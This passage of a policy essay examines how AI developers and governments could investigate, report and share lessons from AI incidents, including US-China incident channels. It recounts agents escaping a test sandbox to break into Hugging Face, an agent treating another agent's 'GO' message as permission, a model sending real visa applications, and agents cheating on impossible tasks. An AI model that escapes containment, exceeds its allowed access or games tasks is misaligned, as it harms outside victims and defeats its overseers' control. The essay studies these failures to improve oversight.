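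Outside evaluators who work within a company come closer. Amodei proposed this in September 2026. The next month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations, including METR, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Companies can let these evaluators in more easily because they do not sell competing models. But they lack INPO's main advantage, since they have not run a frontier developer and cannot say how their own company solved the same problem.

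Frontier AI developers have no known equivalent of the nuclear operators' mutual insurer, which considers outside safety reviews when it sets premiums. Hoefer expects insurers to learn from incident records which precautions reduce risk. If so, insurance is unlikely to start the exchange of AI lessons, because insurers need the incident data before they can price the risk.

### Independent investigation

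Investigators can collect the wreckage of a plane crash themselves, but after an AI incident the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, point out that outsiders seem to have examined the Hugging Face break-in only with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body like the NTSB, with power to demand documents and testimony. To limit the burden on companies, its investigations would start only after defined events, cover only the incident in question and protect some confidential information.

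Senator Edward Markey has proposed a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board would have no regulatory role but could issue subpoenas, which the Cyber Safety Review Board could not. It would publish its findings and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. This would give the board a stronger legal position than its predecessor, whose members the Trump administration dismissed. But its remit centres on cyberattacks, especially those on federal systems and critical infrastructure, so it might not investigate an AI agent that caused harm in some other way.

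Legal powers are of little use if the evidence no longer exists. Compliance with the federal request to preserve it is voluntary, and Kara's brief for GovAI recommends making specific data preservation compulsory.

An investigator with the saved model and a copy of the test environment can run the accident again, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft. However, a model may behave differently each time it gets the same task. If a failure happens in one run out of 1,000, an investigator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it in every run is 0.999^3000, or about 0.05. The result also depends on how well the copy matches the original conditions, including live websites and messages from other agents.

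Even a failure that reappears may remain unexplained. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that researchers had not agreed on methods for investigating AI incidents. The two inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in later gave different accounts of what the agents were trying to do. Aviation's methods should work better for investigating what people did. An investigator can use interviews and internal messages to find out who received the June security alert and why the test continued, without understanding a neural network. Another company can use those findings even after both models are obsolete.

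### Mandatory reports and near misses

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions. Applying these to NASA's system and California's SB 53 shows why one system rarely serves both learning and accountability:

| Dimension | NASA's system | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly accountability and official oversight |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to a body that does not regulate them | Developers and the public, to the state |
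| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and some security |
| How far the danger went | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents | Mostly actual harm, plus some deception |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Confidential, then stripped of names | The state knows the company; the public cannot request the report |
| What happens next | Alerts, a public database and a newsletter | Official review and an annual summary |

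Separate voluntary and mandatory systems avoid the conflict between the two aims. The disagreement is over which of them should receive near misses.

Kara wants the mandatory system to receive them, as one of seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
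4. Make it easier to establish which agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The argument for mandatory reporting is that a voluntary system lets the company with the most to lose decide whether to report. In 2026 the public learned of incidents from outside researchers, victims, government testers or the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. The seventh recommendation also covers what happens after a report arrives, the stage at which the warnings about Route 4 near Washington failed.

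The Frontier Model Forum fears that a broad duty to report would make important signals harder to spot and discourage voluntary sharing. It also says that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports because companies have not yet found the cause. Wei and Heim's evidence partly supports the Forum. They found that near-miss reporting systems in other industries are usually voluntary, and that there is agreement in the literature they reviewed that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

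The objection about volume is weaker for AI than for aviation. NASA handles thousands of reports a month, while a regulator could read every incident that frontier developers disclosed in 2026. A duty to report every odd action by an agent would still produce far too many reports. Lawmakers could instead require reports only when an agent gets past a control, and leave failed attempts to voluntary channels. OpenAI's agents would have met that threshold when they reached the internet in May. To meet the objection about deadlines, companies could send a short first notice, as Wei and Heim suggest, then correct and extend it as they investigate.

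The wording of a reporting duty matters too. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach reporting. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

A law that applies only after serious harm would not cover an Anthropic incident that Hoefer describes. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real one and sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, but the same behavior on a bank's website could do much more damage.

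*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes the strictest proposal. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose unacceptable dangers. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without security training to find and exploit software flaws. If such a person did this with the model's help, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate with access to the model, then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

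Ortega's proposal would require developers to act on each other's failures, which a newsletter or database cannot do. It also gives "incident" a clear meaning for each system, based on the developer's own claims. But companies would be reporting to an agency that could order changes, which would give them a reason to write vague claims and cautious reports. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would probably exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in an internal test, mostly with an unreleased model.

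Even Ortega's 24-hour deadline would not help while a company has not noticed the incident, as with Anthropic's false tip to the police.

### Would pilots' immunity work for a company?

A candid report helps other engineers by explaining what failed, who knew and when. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors want the same information. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The physicians were only predicting their own behavior, but companies also worry that their reports could be used against them in court.

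Supporters of a safe harbour for AI often point to the one for pilots. The FAA waives the penalty for a pilot who meets four conditions, and each becomes harder to apply to a developer:

| Condition for a pilot | Possible equivalent for a developer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake was inadvertent | Nobody instructed the agent, and the company did not know of the weakness | A company can know through one team and not another |
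| It involved no accident, crime or lack of competence | No serious harm to outsiders | This excludes some of the most instructive incidents |
| No violation in the past five years | No repeat of a failure the company has already reported | A literal copy would run out after a developer's first case |
| A report within 10 days of when the pilot knew, or should have known | A report within days of when a reasonable search of the logs would have found the event | Someone must decide how much searching is reasonable |

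On these terms, OpenAI would get no immunity for breaking into Hugging Face. It might have received some if it had reported in May that its agents had reached the internet, before they harmed an outside organisation. Other developers would have gained most from a report at that point. Starting the deadline when a company "should have known" about an incident would also improve on current AI rules, because a company could not delay the deadline by leaving its logs unread.

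Pilots also have more reason than AI companies to report mistakes. A pilot who misreads a clearance is aboard the aircraft and shares the danger, while an AI developer can harm people who never chose to deal with it. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's essay, added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without waiting for a report, whereas nobody outside an AI company can see its tests. Pilots therefore file reports partly because someone may already have noticed the mistake.

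Invented figures show how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that others discover an unreported failure, *F* the penalty if they do, and *R* the cost of reporting it, mainly in lost customers. If a report removes the whole penalty, a company that considers only these costs will report when

*p* × *F* > *R*

If a company faces a $20 million penalty when an unreported incident is discovered, and reporting the incident would cost $5 million, it will report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. At 10%, silence has an expected cost of only $2 million, so even complete immunity will not persuade the company to report. A safe harbour therefore works best alongside inspections, preserved logs and heavier penalties for concealment. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes both protection from liability for developers that take part and legal sanctions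 for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

The strongest objection to protecting companies that report failures is that victims might find it harder to win compensation. The FAA's waiver removes a public penalty but does not stop an injured passenger from suing, and a company whose AI agent damaged someone's business should not get more protection than that. Barring the report from court, as American law does with NTSB reports, would in principle be fairer to both sides. But a plane crash leaves other evidence, while an AI victim may have only the developer's logs. The law would have to keep the company's analysis out of court and still let courts obtain the logs.

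Kara's suggestion of a trial is sensible because much depends on these details. A government could begin by promising not to use reports of near misses to impose fines, then compare how many reports it received, and how candid they were, before and after the promise. Incidents that harmed outsiders would still be subject to ordinary law.

### Does competition law stand in the way?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm to competition.

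Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that sharing incident reports is unlikely to cause serious trouble under this test. The danger comes from information that helps companies coordinate, such as future prices, product plans or release dates. For example, a developer can report that its agent lost an instruction when it summarised a long task, without adding that it will delay its new agent until March. Competitors could use that date to work out how long they have before they face a new product.

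Even a small legal risk can keep a cautious company quiet, though, and officials have given companies some reason to worry. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his staff discussed information-sharing and collaboration every day. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, had not replaced them by July 2026.

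That article also gives a reason for suspicion, which is that a company that helps set a safety standard can influence whether and when a competitor's model meets it. The same problem applies to incidents on a smaller scale, since a group that defines what counts as a dangerous failure could choose a definition that doesn't cover its members' products.

Felstead discusses several remedies:

| Remedy | What it would do | Limit |
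|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The Act already puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount | It excludes agreements to restrict output, and Congress would have to act |
| Copy the exemption for sharing cyber threats | Declare that sharing defined AI safety information does not break antitrust law | Congress must define the information, and has struggled to renew the original |
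| New guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain which kinds of sharing are safe | Guidelines do not bind private plaintiffs |
| A "business review" letter | The Justice Department comments on one specific plan | Slower, and limited to that plan |

Enforcers from both parties doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety. The Justice Department has reportedly considered new guidance, which could build on a 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely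 to break the law.

Much of the current argument is about developers agreeing to slow down, which carries a much greater legal risk than exchanging lessons because it limits what customers can buy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts about agreements to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, and one warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. If many of those experts consider guidance enough for such agreements, it should also be enough for sharing incident reports.

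Private lawsuits remain a risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new suit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress. A court could find official guidance persuasive but would not have to follow it. Developers can reduce the risk by exchanging lessons through an intermediary that removes prices, release dates and training plans, and by deciding separately what to do about each lesson.

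## Can rival states share failure lessons?

In the early 1960s the United States explained to the Soviet Union how it kept people from using American nuclear weapons without permission. In the 1990s it withheld similar help from China. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why a country would withhold such help when an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere would threaten everyone. Political scientists usually point to the political drawbacks of helping a rival or the risk of spreading weapons technology. Ding argues that the complexity of a safety technology also determines whether a country can share it.

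### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm without a code, and the people guarding it do not have the code until their leaders send it. A thief or a rogue officer would have a weapon that doesn't work. The earliest links were little more than combination locks. Later ones can disable the weapon after several wrong attempts and are built deep into its electronics, so explaining how to fit one can reveal how the weapon works.

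Ding compares four cases:

| Country | Years | Safety technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Simple | Shared it |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared it |

A simple safety technology can be shared just by describing it. An engineer who hears that a strap across the body protects a car passenger can design a seatbelt without seeing one. The first permissive action links were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

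A complex device also depends on know-how that nobody has fully written down, such as how to tell whether a lock will still hold after a fire. Engineers pass this on by working together. They also have to judge in each conversation how much they can explain without revealing the weapon's design. Ding argues that they can do this only if earlier cooperation has built trust between them.

The heads of the Russian and American weapons laboratories visited each other in 1992, and joint work followed. China's relationship with the American laboratories was weaker. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science and safety that was eager to learn. But Chinese and American weapons laboratories had been in contact for only a few years when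 accusations of Chinese spying ended those contacts in the late 1990s.

Four cases are too few to fully separate the effects of complexity from those of politics. Russia in the 1990s needed American money and was much less of a rival than the Soviet Union had been, while the spying accusations would have made it difficult to give China any help, however simple. Ding's theory is more convincing about what kind of help is possible once two governments want to cooperate than about whether they will want to.

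Relationships between experts can also decay. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. In July 2026, NTI helped bring experts from both countries together at the centre to keep unofficial discussions going (NTI, 2026).

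### Is a failure lesson like a seatbelt?

Many failure lessons are simple enough for a rival to understand. The one-sentence notice that might have prevented the damage at Three Mile Island would have made sense to a Soviet engineer running a pressurised water reactor. A Chinese AI developer can likewise understand, without help from OpenAI, that agents may cheat when they face impossible tasks.

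Repairing a failure is more likely to need know-how than describing it. Anthropic could explain in a sentence that its reward system had seen a model's private reasoning. OpenAI needed a special tool to find the same error in its own training, and experiments to judge how much harm it had done. An incident report can often convey what happened, the conditions and the failed defences as ideas, but it may not be able to convey the fix that way if the fix depends on how a company trains its models.

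Simple lessons also require less trust because they are easier to check. A government might suspect that a rival's warning about AI agents is false or incomplete, as the first Soviet account of Chernobyl was. But a developer can test the warning by giving its own agents impossible tasks and seeing what they do. It would be much harder to check a rival's claim that a new training method had fixed the problem.

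In one respect, a failure lesson is harder to share than a safety device, because an incident report reveals a weakness that an enemy may be able to use. The United States could describe the locks on its weapons without admitting that any weapon had a fault. In the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents took a "GO" message from another agent as permission to continue. A competitor would see this as a flaw to test for, while a hostile intelligence service might try to send such a message itself. OpenAI has already published this detail, so telling China about it adds little risk. Sharing an unpublished weakness in a military system would add more.

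### What American nuclear export rules allow

American law already restricts some safety knowledge less than the technology it concerns. The rules in 10 CFR Part 810 govern the help that American companies and individuals may give to civilian nuclear programmes abroad. Most help with reactors in China or Russia needs specific permission from the Secretary of Energy. But the rules give a general authorisation for "operational safety information or assistance" to existing civilian reactors in other countries. The reactors must be under international safeguards, checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and the Department of Energy must receive written notice and approve the activity in writing.

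Publicly available information falls outside the rules, so an American engineer can publish a warning about a jammed valve without permission. Privately explaining to a Chinese plant how to keep the valve from jamming could come under the general authorisation, but helping to design a new reactor could not.

This works because running a reactor and designing one are largely separate jobs, so WANO's members can compare how they run their plants without exchanging blueprints. A similar exception for AI would be harder to write because frontier developers design the models they run, and advice on operating an agent safely can also be advice on building a better one.

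### What safety cooperation could give away

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, explains how safety techniques could make a rival's AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can also make it follow whichever values its developer prefers. A test of a model's hacking ability can also be used to train that ability. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips.

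RAND accepts that China's researchers would probably make most of these discoveries themselves in time, but points out that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. It therefore considers less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, safer to discuss.

Bucknall and colleagues make a more systematic comparison. They ask whether cooperation in a given area of safety research could:

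1. advance the most capable AI systems worldwide
2. improve a rival's capabilities relative to one's own
3. expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure
4. give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
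|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems or computing facilities) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and research software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of capability and safety) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

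Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on argument rather than measurement. They conclude that verification and protocols may be the best areas for rivals to cooperate on, but they do not rule out the other two.

They discuss incident reporting under protocols, the safest area, but they mean agreeing on standards, such as what counts as an incident and what a report should contain. This carries minimal risk because the two sides would be writing down things they both already know. A useful incident report, by contrast, contains information the other side doesn't have. RAND suggests that the United States could learn from China's experience of running reporting schemes, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. Neither work shows that exchanging the reports themselves is low-risk.

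The four questions are still useful for judging individual reports. A short account of the Hugging Face break-in would do little to advance AI or help a rival catch up, because it could leave out how OpenAI trains its models. If the victim had been a power company, the account might expose weaknesses in the electricity supply. An account could also help attackers if it were published before the flaws the agents used were fixed. Governments could reduce these two risks by leaving out details about the victim and describing flaws only after they are fixed.

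Rival states could also agree in advance on how much detail to share. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A standard incident form could set a similar limit, perhaps with fields for the type of task, the control that failed and the test that would reveal the same fault, but none for the model's training.

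### Could safer systems make a rival bolder?

Even a lesson that reveals no technology could be dangerous if it encourages a rival to take more risks. RAND compares safety techniques to "seatbelts and brakes", which can let a driver go faster. American officials feared, for example, that if Pakistan had better control over its nuclear weapons, it would keep them closer to readiness and the overall danger would rise.

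China might put more reliable AI into its armed forces, which would make it a stronger opponent. If the systems were safer but still unreliable, they could also start a crisis or cause an accident that spread beyond China's borders.

This objection applies more to fixes than to warnings. A general who hears that another country's AI agents ignored their limits has a reason to wait, but one who receives a proven method for controlling them has a reason to go ahead. A warning could still make officers overconfident if they believed that engineers had found the only serious fault. The Pakistani example shows only what American officials expected, because they withheld the locks and Pakistan's behavior with them was never tested.

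A government also has to weigh the danger of leaving a rival's systems unsafe. An AI agent that escapes from a Chinese test could attack an American hospital as easily as a Chinese one. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when a failure could accidentally cause harm across borders, and weakest when it mainly limits what a rival's army can do.

### The channel announced in September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, and their governments then announced two arrangements for AI. They set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),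 a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both governments' texts. The two governments also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The announcement's wording leaves the most important questions open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asking whether "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. The announcement also set no threshold for using the channel and no rule for what the receiving government may do with the information.

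Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim of the Hugging Face break-in had been a Chinese company, the United States would have had to tell China about it under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.

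The governments were supposed to settle the details when Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Bucknall and colleagues rate cooperation on evaluations as riskier than cooperation on protocols, so such an exchange would have been more ambitious than agreeing on an incident form.

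Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The main AI result emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed on human involvement in major military operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. It resembles a narrower agreement from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

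Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The incident channel seems to have made less visible progress. By late November neither government appeared to have published a definition of an incident, a threshold for reporting one or the names of the offices responsible, though they may have settled some of this in private.

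The wider relationship makes quick progress unlikely. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that analysts expected Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

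### A government can't pass on what it doesn't know

In both countries, private companies hold most of the information the channel would need. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments could then agree on when to notify each other.

In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate article, Lee and Hedlin examine the gap on each side. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. State laws cover only some incidents, and the federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary. The main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. The US body would struggle to check a company's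 account of an incident, let alone find one that the company had missed.

China has almost the reverse problem. Its government has wide powers over technology companies, and its cybersecurity rules require fast reports of some damaging incidents. But several agencies share responsibility for AI. Lee and Hedlin point out that some lack technical skill, and that many of the most experienced specialists work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records.

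The Australian government did not learn of the June break-in at its Medicare portal until September. If the portal had belonged to China, American officials might also have had nothing to tell Beijing until September, even with a perfect hotline, unless someone had been required to report the break-in to them.

The country under attack may therefore notice first. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Governments would need a channel for asking questions as well as making announcements. If Chinese officials could ask whether an attack came from an American AI test, the US government could ask American developers to search their records. This would still require the companies to cooperate and someone in the government to know whom to call.

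Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, agree in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but they advise against waiting for it to improve before setting up a channel. Writing before the September summit, they argued that setting one up takes time and costs little, and that the risks are growing quickly. Both countries can improve domestic reporting while they set up the channel, though officials would have to remember that silence from the other side may only mean that a company has not told its government.

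### Warnings and lessons

A warning during a crisis is meant to stop the harm and prevent a misunderstanding. A lesson afterwards is meant to prevent another failure. "Incident channel" could mean either, but they need different people and different information:

| | Warning during a crisis | Lesson afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is this an attack, and how can we stop it? | Why did the defences fail, and what should others change? |
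| Timing | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months |
| Content | Systems affected, whether anyone intended it, whom to contact | Conditions, failed defences and fix |
| People | Officials on duty, with technical staff | Engineers and investigators |
| Main danger | Nobody answers, or nobody believes the message | The report reveals technology or a weakness |
| Nuclear equivalent | The hotline between Washington and Moscow | Exchanges through WANO |

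In a crisis, a government first needs to know whether its rival is attacking it. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either country could assure the other that this was not deliberate. A message that an agent had escaped from a test, with an offer to help shut it down, might prevent retaliation. The message would not need to explain why the sandbox failed, which the developer probably wouldn't know yet.

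Existing phone lines between the United States and China are poorly suited to sharing lessons from failures. Karson and Koh note that one military line requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. China did not answer American calls on another line in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan. A new line could fail the same way if a government refused calls to show anger. Karson and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run it. They would also exclude deliberate attacks by either state from its scope and use it for routine exchanges between emergencies.

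The two governments could discuss failure lessons in routine exchanges. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Discussing an old incident each month would give technical staff a concrete subject. Over time they would learn the other side's vocabulary and whose statements they could rely on. Ding's work on nuclear safety suggests that such contacts could also make more complex cooperation possible later.

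The September agreement does not explicitly provide for this work. Its dialogue on "risks and benefits" could include lessons from incidents, but high-level officials who meet a few times a year are unlikely to discuss why a safety check missed a changed setting. Engineers would need their own working group, with agreed limits on what they may disclose.

The United States might gain more than China from such a group. Chinese engineers can already read the detailed accounts that American developers have published of several failures. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October 2026 outside researchers reported that agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division said that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during evaluations of other companies'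 models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

That case could be a good subject for a first exchange. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have also had agents reach real websites during tests. Engineers from both countries could compare how they isolate tests and detect when an agent gets out, without discussing how anyone trained the models.
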